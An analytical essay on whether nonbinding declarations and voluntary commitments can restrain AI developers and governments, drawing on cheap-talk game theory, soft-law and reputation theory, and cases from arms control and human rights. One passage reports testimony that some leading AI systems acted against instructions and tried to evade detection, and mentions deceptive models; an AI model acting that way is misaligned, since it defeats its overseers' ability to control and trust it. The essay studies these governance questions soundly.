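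Suppose a country loses 10 if it is unarmed when its rival builds. Building costs between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely, and brings a gain of 0.4 if the rival doesn't build. Only the 5 percent of countries with costs below 0.4 would build regardless. But that 5 percent risk leads other countries with low costs to build in self-defense, which raises the share to 11 percent. The higher risk leads more countries to build, and the share rises to 18, 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and then 100 percent. Every country builds, although 95 percent would have preferred that neither did.

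Talk seems unlikely to help, since every country wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found that it can help anyway, in a surprising way. With the numbers above, countries sort themselves like this:

| Cost of building | Share | Message | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | 19% | Conciliatory | Builds regardless |
| About 1.5 to 2.9 | 17% | Aggressive | Holds back only if the other is also aggressive |
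| Above about 2.9 | 64% | Conciliatory | Holds back if the other is also conciliatory |

Countries in the middle row care most about doing the same as the other side. Sounding aggressive provokes more arming, but it means they always know what to expect. If both countries send aggressive messages, each learns that the other is not among the most dangerous, so both hold back. If one is aggressive and the other conciliatory, both arm.

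The aggressive messages also help the countries in the bottom row. Fear spread because each group gave the next, slightly less belligerent group a reason to arm. Once the middle group has identified itself, a country that receives a conciliatory message knows that the sender isn't in that group, so the fear stops spreading. In this example, the chance that both countries hold back rises from zero to about 44 percent. It approaches 100 percent as countries that would build regardless become very rare.

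A conciliatory country still risks being fooled. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one but didn't intend to comply. They think the 1963 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear tests may have been sincere on both sides. Their model explains how both sincere and deceptive agreements could occur, but a government can't use it to determine which kind of partner it is facing.

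Hostile statements can be informative too. A threat may drive a rival to arm, find allies or strike first, so a country has a reason not to threaten lightly. Trager (2010) uses this reasoning in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* to show that an adversary's costless statements can change what others believe about its intentions.

For AI, the mutual-fear model offers the strongest theoretical reason to think declarations could work between governments that distrust each other. It applies if each government would accept a shared limit but worries that the other wouldn't, and not if each is determined to lead whatever the other does. The model also has only two players. With ten companies in the race, the chance that at least one would race regardless of the others is much higher.

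### Why states talk in moral terms

In *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, Goldsmith and Posner (2002) argue that purely selfish states could have good reasons to appeal to morality and law. They are replying to people who think states care about both, and who often point out that governments constantly make such appeals. These people argue that if everyone knew states were purely selfish, nobody would believe the appeals and governments would stop making them.

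One reason states talk about shared principles is that silence could make them look like bad partners. States want partners who value long-term cooperation over a quick gain. Such talk requires no sacrifice, so states that value cooperation do it, and those that don't copy them to avoid standing out. Everyone ends up talking this way, so the talk is almost useless for telling which states value cooperation. States can also use moral language to coordinate, by indicating which acts they will treat as cooperation and which as cheating.

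On this account, governments would sign a declaration against deceptive AI whether or not they cared about deception. That makes it hard to explain why some governments didn't sign the Paris Declaration, unless signing had some disadvantage or refusing had none.

Goldsmith and Posner show that selfish states could produce all this rhetoric, but that is not evidence that they do. Critics of their later book, *The Limits of International Law*, similarly complained that its case studies relied on guesses about governments' motives. Michael Scharf, an international lawyer, tried to learn what moved governments by talking to the ten living former Legal Advisers of the US State Department. That is better than guessing, but the advisers have a reason to remember their advice as important, and much of it concerned binding law.

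### Costlier signals

If words are too easy to imitate, a developer can make a sacrifice instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

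*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it lets a new model help build its successors. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that Anthropic is also giving up some capabilities work by moving a significant number of researchers to safety.

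To be convincing, a signal of sincerity has to hurt a developer that plans to race more than it hurts a sincere one. Suppose a rival will restrain itself if it believes a developer's promise and race if it doesn't. A sincere developer gets 4 instead of 2 if the rival believes it, a gain of 2. A developer that plans to race alone gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3, so it would sacrifice more to be believed. Giving money to charity would therefore prove little. Losing training time probably meets the requirement, because a racer values speed more.

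The delay may still set Anthropic back less than it appears to, because its smaller-scale research continues and it may recover some of the lost time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate measures how much time the world gains rather than how much Anthropic gives up, and a company could lose a good deal of ground without slowing the field much. But it suggests that the delay matters mainly as a signal to competitors.

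Competitors also have to believe that the delay is happening. Until they can check, the announcement is itself cheap talk. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation in Amodei's essay, one of which would help by embedding outside evaluators in companies and giving them the same sort of access as employees.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric. An agreed metric would make the promise specific enough for others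 to test.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Farrell and Rabin write that two people who propose different plans can end up like pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to avoid each other. More talk usually solves that problem when both sides want a deal, although they may waste much of the gain arguing over whose plan to use.

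### Which game do they think they are in?

The two companies' statements fit the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 3. Both companies describe shared restraint as the best outcome and a rival's progress as a reason for caution. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If racing meant losing control, that preference would rule out a payoff of 5 from racing alone. But a developer with a payoff of 5 would say the same thing, so the statement doesn't show which payoff they have. Amodei wants legislation, which suggests that he doesn't expect everyone to keep a promise.

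CeSIA's view that developers are bound to abandon voluntary principles makes sense if the payoff for racing alone is 5. The Beijing scientists thought uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for everyone, including whoever built it, which implies a much lower payoff. They still asked for enforcement, perhaps because they doubted that every developer and government agreed with them. A developer that thinks it can win the race safely may still put the payoff at 5.

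On 18 September, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The plaintiffs must think, contrary to CeSIA, that costless public statements can lead rivals to restrain themselves.

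The plaintiffs' assumption has support in economics. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The offer is not self-signalling, because each firm would like the other to cut output whatever it plans to do itself. They still think the law is right to be wary of such talk, since experiments suggest that it can help firms collude. Collusion on prices harms customers, but a safety promise between rivals could work through the same mechanism and benefit the public.

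The suit also gives companies a reason to say less to one another. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without either, companies may limit themselves to public statements that their lawyers have made vague, which would make it harder for rivals to tell what they have promised.

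## Soft law and the pull of reputation

States often choose not to put their promises into treaties, even though doing so would make them harder to break. Private companies seldom make written agreements that no court could enforce. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, think it would be surprising if General Motors signed one with its major suppliers. Governments routinely make such agreements, on subjects as serious as bank regulation and nuclear exports.

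### Why states choose not to be bound

Nonbinding agreements are usually quicker to conclude than binding ones. The political scientist Charles Lipson pointed out in 1991 that they let governments avoid ratification, in which a legislature approves a treaty. Governments can also make them quietly and change them later. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal deal. Abbott and Snidal added in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that softer agreements help states deal with uncertainty, intrude less on their sovereignty and make it easier for states that want different things to compromise.

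Guzman and Meyer think the point about ratification applies to fewer countries than it seems to. Authoritarian rulers seldom need a legislature's consent, and a British-style government normally controls its parliament. Even an American president can avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by winning a simple majority in both houses of Congress, or sometimes by acting alone. They also reject the idea that soft law suits cautious states, because it lets a state's partners leave as easily as the state itself.

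Uncertainty is a more convincing reason to choose soft law. A sensible rule may be out of date in five years, and amending a treaty usually takes everyone's consent. Under soft law, a state that thinks a rule is obsolete can break it openly, with modest consequences, and invite others to follow. Guzman and Meyer expect this to appeal to states when they doubt they could renegotiate the rule and when one or a few states can lead the rest to a new version. AI fits this description well because tests of dangerous abilities become outdated quickly and few countries have leading developers. But if the leading countries can change a prohibition by violating it, it offers other countries little protection.

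Quick agreements also give states less chance to show that they are sincere. Verdier points out in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* that informal agreements lack signals that take effort to send, such as a hard fight over ratification.

Sceptics reply that states choose soft law when they don't intend to change. Easy exit attracts governments that expect to leave, and the ones that comply may be doing what they would have done anyway. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, like Guzman and Meyer, answers that a government that gives up legal force has made a concession, so it can ask for stricter content in return. A strict text without legal force may then change conduct more than a weak treaty. This is plausible where negotiators make that trade, but the Paris Declaration shows little sign of it, since its promises are nonbinding and heavily qualified.

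A nonbinding text can also influence conduct by interpreting a binding rule. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that a country may use force to defend an ally only after an armed attack on that ally. The ruling bound only the two parties, but lawyers now rely on it to explain what self-defense means for every state. A declaration that certain help from an AI model counts as assistance under the Biological Weapons Convention might have a similar effect, although a group of signatories has less authority than a court.

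### What a broken promise costs

A state that breaks an international agreement rarely pays damages. It risks retaliation, the end of its partner's cooperation under the same agreement, and harm to its reputation. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, concentrates on reputation. Other states will give more in exchange for a promise from a government that usually keeps its word, so a breach makes later agreements harder to get. Once the chance of being caught is included, a state should keep its promise when

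gain from breach < chance that others notice × value of the future cooperation it would lose

Breaking a soft-law commitment does less harm to a state's reputation than breaking a treaty, because a treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make. Suppose a state would gain 8 from a breach. If others noticed, it would lose future cooperation worth 20 after breaking a treaty, but only 12 after breaking a nonbinding promise.

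| Chance that others notice | Expected loss, treaty | Expected loss, soft law | Promises worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 12 | Both |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | Treaty only |
| 30% | 6 | 3.6 | Neither |

Negotiators can adjust more than legal form, and Guzman (2003), in *Design of International Agreements*, pointed out that they can make up for weakness in one feature with strength in another. If inspections raised the chance of detection to 90 percent, breaking the nonbinding promise would carry an expected loss of 10.8, slightly more than breaking the treaty at 50 percent. On these numbers, critics of the Paris Declaration could ask for inspections instead of a treaty and get about the same deterrence.

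A government's reputation changes only when observers learn something new from its conduct. If a reliable government would accept a loss of up to 10 units to keep a promise, and an unreliable one a loss of only 4, both will keep a promise when the loss is 2 and break it when the loss is 15. Observers can tell them apart only when the loss is between 4 and 10. In Guzman's example, Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. A country in a civil war also wouldn't lose much credit for neglecting an environmental treaty if everyone knew that its officials couldn't safely reach parts of the country.

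Concern for reputation may do little to make developers follow AI declarations. A developer earns no credit for endorsing outside tests that it already supported. And if everyone expects developers to race when the prize is large enough, one that races will do little damage to its reputation.

Guzman and Meyer use the loss of reputation to explain why even sincere states might prefer soft law. When a court awards damages, one party receives what the other pays, but nobody receives the reputation that a violator loses. Suppose that others always notice a breach, that the partner loses 25 from it, and that the violator loses 12 in reputation for breaking soft law or 20 for breaking a treaty. If a state stood to gain 15 from a breach, a treaty would deter it but soft law would not, and breaking the soft law would leave the two states worse off by 22 in total (15 − 12 − 25). If the state stood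 to gain 30, it would break either kind of promise, and the treaty would only destroy another 8 in reputation.

With these numbers, soft law is better for the pair if the large temptation is more than 2.75 times as likely as the moderate one. This is a reasonable basis for choosing soft law, but it partly supports the sceptics, because states that choose it for this reason already expect temptations that no treaty would overcome.

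### Whose reputation, and for what?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that a breach harms a state's reputation as much as this account assumes. They imagine hiring a teenager to build a website and finding that he can't program. If he had just moved into the neighborhood, you might also decide not to let him look after your house. If he had done such jobs well for years, you would conclude only that he was a poor programmer. They argue that states draw similarly narrow conclusions because they have long histories with one another.

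Downs and Jones argue that a breach lowers trust only in agreements that are burdensome to keep for similar reasons and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. A country that abandons a minor fishing agreement, for example, gives its NATO allies little reason to worry. They found virtually no examples in the literature of a breach in one field, such as the environment, damaging a state's reputation in every other field. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that broke a safety promise might lose regulators' trust in its next safety promise but keep its customers.

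Guzman replies that separate reputations can make the incentive stronger. If good conduct elsewhere can't repair a bad record on trade, a country that depends on trade agreements has to guard that record closely. But the effect is weaker in fields where a state wants few agreements, so a government with no interest in future agreements on AI has little reason to protect its reputation there.

A state's reputation may also not matter to the people who make its decisions. Brewster (2009) points out in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that the government that decides whether to comply may be out of office before the consequences arrive. A leader with two years left in office has little reason to protect benefits that will go to a successor.

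The effect of reputation also depends on whom other countries blame. Brewster discusses the harm the Bush administration was said to have done to America's reputation by its treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. A new president could repair the damage fairly easily if foreigners blamed the administration. The damage would last much longer if they blamed the American system of government, but presidents would then have little reason to behave well, because none could do much to change the country's reputation.

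Exclusion from later agreements, the usual penalty for a bad reputation, works badly when a problem requires everyone's participation. Brewster's example is the Kyoto Protocol, which limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Excluding a country that missed its target from later climate agreements would harm the climate more than the missed target did. Governments would face the same difficulty with a reckless AI developer, since that is the developer they would most want in a safety agreement.

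Brewster's most damaging criticism is that the theory is hard to prove wrong. In 2002 the United States raised steel tariffs in violation of world trade rules. Guzman's approach could support the view that this made every American promise less credible, or equally the view that it damaged American credibility only in a few politically sensitive industries. Guzman's more modest claim, that reputation is one influence among several and is sometimes decisive, survives this criticism, but it leaves open how often that happens.

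Observers may also be unable to tell who is at fault. Guzman and Meyer note that without a neutral judge, an injured state can't easily convince others that its partner broke the agreement. A tribunal would help, but Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that formal remedies can displace reputational sanctions and so make some obligations easier to breach, as the day-care fine may have done.

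Most of these writers measure the damage to a state's reputation by the agreements it can no longer get. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that other states may also take a violation of international law as a sign of a security threat. That would matter more to a major power than losing a few agreements, but breaking a nonbinding text would presumably be a weaker sign.

### Two nuclear agreements without legal force

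In 1979 President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. He stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration announced that it wouldn't seek ratification either. But the administration said it would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer report that both countries did so for several years. In 1985 the United States retired a missile submarine to stay within the limits when a new one entered service. It deliberately exceeded them in late 1986.

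Retiring a submarine is a real change in conduct, but reputation probably explains little of it. Each country's restraint depended on the other's, and either could have answered a breach by building more weapons. The limits were also unusually precise because negotiators had drafted them for a binding treaty. Each side could count much of the other's arsenal by satellite. Two AI developers could make a similar conditional promise more easily than they could check each other's compliance.

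Governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and its 45 members adopted nonbinding guidelines on nuclear exports. The guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India, which had not joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or accepted the required safeguards. Guzman and Meyer credit the guidelines with preventing that trade for years, though some suppliers may have had their own reasons not to trade with India. The guidelines were less successful in restraining the United States, the group's most powerful member.

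By 2005 the United States had come to see India as a stable democracy and a promising market. It negotiated a nuclear deal with India without first going to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in September 2008 the group exempted India from its guidelines despite many members' objections. The guidelines did cause some delay, because American law contained much the same ban and Congress had to amend it.

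Guzman and Meyer treat this as a useful feature of soft law because a leading state updated a rule it thought was outdated. But the prohibition failed to restrain a powerful state that had a good reason to break it, and prohibitions are supposed to work in such cases.

### What AI companies did with their promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 items and searched the companies' public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that they had carried out each one. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreeing about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

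The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Anthropic second with 80, while Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied widely from one commitment to another:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and how safe they are | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
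| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behavior | 35% |
| Use AI to address major social problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for weights come from two different scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company.

A company could keep a promise and still score low, because the researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company might sensibly keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. Since hidden compliance and hidden neglect both score zero, the method can't test the reputation theory's prediction that companies neglect promises outsiders can't check.

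Rewards for reporting flaws provide a fairer test, since a company that offers them wants people to know about them. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of those probably had no such program for their AI systems. But the commitments covered only models more powerful than existing ones, and some signatories hardly developed models at all, so a few of the zeros may belong to companies that the commitment did not require to act.

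Some of the high scores are no more informative. Companies that made no audio or images passed the first item in the table automatically, and the eight that made them averaged 84 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model has to do that anyway.

The tests for dangerous behavior are the most relevant to red lines. The companies had promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers that included help with biological and chemical weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for the whole list. They were also the only two that had arranged to share nonpublic information with the US government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

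The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. This fits Guzman's theory. He expects parties to take the most care of their reputations when a good one would bring them the most future agreements, and the forum's members constantly deal with governments on AI. But they are also large or specialized AI developers, for which the commitments made more sense to begin with. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories, which also scored higher, already worked in ways that suited the commitments.

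Nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so the scores can't show how much the promises changed their behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to supply this information. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure whether low scorers lost customers, staff or influence, and without some such loss, reputation can't enforce a promise. The Biden administration, which obtained the commitments, left office in January 2025. Its successor didn't cancel them, but the officials who had received them were no longer in office to ask about them.

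Companies' promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to a prohibition. Sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also agreed that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would set limits on acceptable risk and publish policies for assessing it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organizations had joined by then.

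Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This standard is strict because it groups a company that missed one detail with a company that did nothing. Still, reputation should have been most likely to work on a promise like this, since publishing a policy takes little effort, others can easily check it, and the companies knew the deadline nine months in advance.

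Mistral AI signed the Paris Declaration despite its earlier lapse. If a poor record made others less willing to accept a company's later promises, the lapse should have been a disadvantage when governments next invited companies to sign a declaration. The governments may have thought it minor, or Mistral may have corrected it since. They also had a reason, which Brewster gives, to exclude no one, because the agreement needed wide participation. Brewster notes that even the worst abusers of human rights keep receiving invitations to join new treaties on the subject.

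## Legitimacy and the adoption of international rules at home

Reputation restrains a government only if its officials compare what they would gain from a breach with what they would lose. Several international lawyers think officials often follow a rule without making that comparison, because they respect the process that produced it or because following it has become part of their job. If these lawyers are right, a declaration could influence even governments that would lose nothing by ignoring it.

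Thomas Franck, who taught law at New York University, called this influence a rule's "compliance pull". In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that governments feel it when they believe that a rule came about, and operates, through a proper process. He gave four tests:

- Determinacy: the text makes clear what the rule forbids.
- Symbolic validation: a solemn vote, a ceremony or a long pedigree shows that the rule has authority.
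- Coherence: the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules.
- Adherence: the rule belongs to a wider system, which includes rules about how to make rules.

Franck recounts that during the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, the US Navy came across a ship carrying Chinese missiles to Iran. The Defense Department wanted to intercept it, but the State Department objected that the law of neutrality gave the United States no right to do so, and the Navy let the ship pass. The Navy could easily have ignored the rule, so the rule seems to have restrained a powerful state, though officials may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with China. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a state followed a rule out of respect for it or out of prudence.

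In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most breaches of treaties are not deliberate. The wording may be unclear, the government may lack money or staff, or the change may take longer than negotiators expected. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so the Chayeses recommended reporting, technical help and persistent discussion in which a government has to explain itself.

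The Montreal Protocol later provided an example. In 1995 Russia and several other countries warned that they would miss the deadline for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals. The treaty's implementation committee worked out a new timetable, foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped production in 2000. The other parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, so Russia faced trade pressure as well as discussion.

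AI developers may lack the capacity to follow a rule they sincerely accept. A developer that accepts a ban on deceptive models may still build a deceptive model, because nobody yet knows how to rule deception out. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Managing such failures would require a forum where developers must explain them. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories saw value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

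Governments may also adopt rules because their peers have. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks call this acculturation in *How to Influence States* (2004). They distinguish it from coercion and persuasion because a government copies the states it identifies with even if nobody has threatened it or convinced it that the rule is right. The political scientist Martha Finnemore, for example, found that governments set up science ministries from the 1950s onward at the urging of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, whether or not they had many scientists to oversee. But a state can adopt a rule this way without changing its conduct.

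Something similar may have happened with AI. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had similar bodies by the end of 2024. The Paris Declaration relies on the network of such institutes to make test results comparable. But these governments all faced the same new technology at the same time, so they might have set up testing bodies without a model to copy.

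### How a rule becomes a habit

Harold Koh gave the fullest account of how an international rule enters a country's own law and routines. *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?* (Koh, 1999) distinguishes complying with a rule from obeying it, which means internalizing the rule, or making it part of one's own values. A driver who slows down at the sight of a police car is complying, while one who keeps to the limit on an empty road has internalized the rule.

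Koh doubts that a rule's legitimacy can explain this change. Most people don't litter in front of others, and he attributes this to habit and peer pressure rather than to any special quality of the rule. On this view, Franck's "legitimacy" mostly describes rules that people have already accepted.

Koh's theory, set out in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), has three steps. First, someone provokes an interaction with a government or official in a forum that can declare what a rule means, such as a court. The forum then interprets the rule. Finally, the interpretation enters domestic life when politicians adopt it as policy, lawmakers or judges make it part of the law, or the public comes to take it for granted.

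Once officials have built a rule into their procedures, it can restrain them in situations nobody foresaw. In 1992 the United States was sending back Haitian refugees it caught on the high seas but bringing those who reached American waters into the country for a hearing. That November the Coast Guard stopped a boat ten miles off Florida and prepared to return the passengers to Haiti. A Justice Department official then learned of a 1988 legal opinion on a proclamation that had extended American waters from three miles to twelve. After consulting the State and Justice Departments, the Coast Guard brought the boat ashore. The government continued to return refugees it caught farther out.

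### The prohibition of torture in American law

Court and congressional records show, step by step, how one of Koh's cases developed. In December 1975 the UN General Assembly adopted, without dissent, a declaration that no state may permit torture and that victims should receive compensation. Like the AI declarations, it was not binding.

The interaction began with a Paraguayan family who alleged that in March 1976 Americo Pena-Irala, the inspector general of police in Asunción, kidnapped 17-year-old Joelito Filartiga and tortured him to death because of his father's politics. A prosecution in Paraguay made no progress. Pena moved to Brooklyn in 1978. Joelito's sister Dolly, who was living in Washington, found out and told the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which arrested him. She and her father then sued him, with lawyers from the Center for Constitutional Rights, under a 1789 statute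 that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of "the law of nations". Judge Eugene Nickerson dismissed the case in May 1979 because he thought earlier rulings excluded a state's treatment of its own citizens from the law of nations, and Pena returned to Paraguay.

The interpretation came from a federal appeals court in New York in June 1980. In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala*, Judge Irving Kaufman wrote for a three-judge panel that international law now prohibited official torture, so the suit could proceed (Kaufman, 1980). He gave the 1975 declaration particular attention. He thought UN declarations spelled out what members had promised in the UN Charter, a binding treaty, and that a declaration could become binding law through custom as states came to follow it. He also cited human rights treaties, the constitutions of more than 55 countries, and a brief in which the Justice and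 State Departments observed that no government claimed a right to torture its own people.

Internalization took another twelve years. Other judges followed Kaufman, but in 1984 Judge Robert Bork questioned whether victims could sue without clearer permission from Congress. In 1986 Senator Arlen Specter introduced a bill to give that permission, and he reintroduced it three times. The Bush administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1989) opposed one version, partly because other countries might retaliate. *The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991* (1991), the Senate Judiciary Committee report that recommended the bill, quoted Kaufman's ruling as evidence of a universal consensus.

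The U.S. Congress' *Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991* (1992) lets victims sue people who commit torture under a foreign government's authority. Its stated purpose is to carry out American obligations under the UN Charter and other agreements. When President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 March 1992, he said in *Statement Signing Torture Victim Protection Act* (Bush, 1992) that he understood it not to cover American military operations abroad or law enforcement.

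The case shows that a nonbinding prohibition can end up in a statute, but not that the declaration was necessary. Kaufman also had treaties and constitutions to rely on, and might have ruled the same way without it. The declaration's clearest contribution was a definition of torture that nearly every government had already accepted.

Koh also credits the Act's drafting and passage with helping to persuade sceptical officials to accept the UN Convention against Torture, a binding treaty. The dates make this doubtful. The 1989 statement opposing the bill strongly supported the treaty, and the Senate approved the treaty in October 1990, more than a year before the Act passed. The drafting, which began in 1986, might still have helped, but the committee presented the bill as a way to carry out the treaty, which suggests that at least some of the influence went from the treaty to the bill.

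The effect on torture itself is harder to find. The Filartigas won a judgment of about $10 million in 1984 and never collected it. Specter told the Senate in 1991 that more than a third of the world's governments still practiced or tolerated torture. After the attacks of September 2001 the CIA tortured detainees, although American criminal law by then forbade torture by American officials abroad. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which had earlier issued the opinion that saved the Haitian passengers, defined torture so narrowly that much of this treatment fell outside the definition. Officials who have made a rule part of their routine also interpret it, and they may interpret it differently when the stakes are high.

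Koh concedes that the process works sporadically, but he doesn't say in advance when it will work. His theory is hard to test because a defeat need not count against it. He and his students lost their case for the Haitian refugees in the Supreme Court, but he counts the later change in American policy as movement toward compliance, even though it followed heavy domestic political pressure and an American intervention in Haiti.

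Landmines provide a better test because Koh made a prediction about them. He suggested that the United States might fully obey the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines within a decade, but it still hasn't joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined and wrote the ban into their law, and their officials followed it for years, but all five left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. Governments that come to see AI as essential to their security might abandon a red line just as openly.

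### Do the rules change conduct, or do compliant states sign?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom challenged the Chayeses' optimism in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states usually comply with treaties and seldom punish one another, but thought this was because most treaties ask for little. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states have more reason to cheat on deep agreements, which therefore need enforcement, and pointed to trade, where stronger enforcement accompanied deeper commitments. But depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty.

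Ronald Mitchell's 1994 research on oil tankers is a partial reply. Governments first limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored the limits. They then required expensive equipment that reduced discharges, and nearly all owners installed it. Demanding rules can therefore succeed where easier ones fail. But inspectors and insurers could see whether a ship had the equipment, and ports could detain ships without it, so the success doesn't show that demanding rules work without enforcement.

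A related problem is that the states most willing to comply may be the ones that sign. Suppose 60 of 100 countries already avoid some kind of conduct and 40 don't. A treaty against it attracts 50 of the 60 and 5 of the 40. If no country changes its behavior, 91 percent of members comply (50 of 55), against 22 percent of non-members (10 of 45), so the treaty looks very effective even though it has had no effect. Comparing the developers that signed the Paris Declaration with those that didn't has the same problem.

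Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics in 166 countries over nearly forty years. After accounting for differences such as wealth, war and democracy, it found that countries that ratified a treaty often treated people no better than countries that didn't, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that governments earn praise for ratifying, which relieves the pressure on them to change, and that weak monitoring lets them avoid changing. If so, signing an AI declaration could substitute for safer conduct.

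Goodman and Jinks replied that her measures were unreliable, because a country that opens its prisons to monitors may look worse once outsiders learn what happens there. They also objected that ratification is one moment in a long process, so a treaty may influence a government before it ratifies. Christopher Fariss supported the first point in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). He argued that monitors had grown stricter over the decades and so gave worse scores for the same conduct. After he corrected for this, governments that had ratified the Convention against Torture tended to treat people better. That result depends on how he modelled the changing standards, and governments may ratify because they are already improving.

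Jana von Stein addressed the selection problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, which forbids restrictions on payments for ordinary trade, imposed fewer restrictions than countries that hadn't. Von Stein noted that the Fund encouraged governments to accept the article only once they had their policies in order. When she used a model that estimated both which countries would accept and which would comply, to account for unrecorded traits such as political will, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

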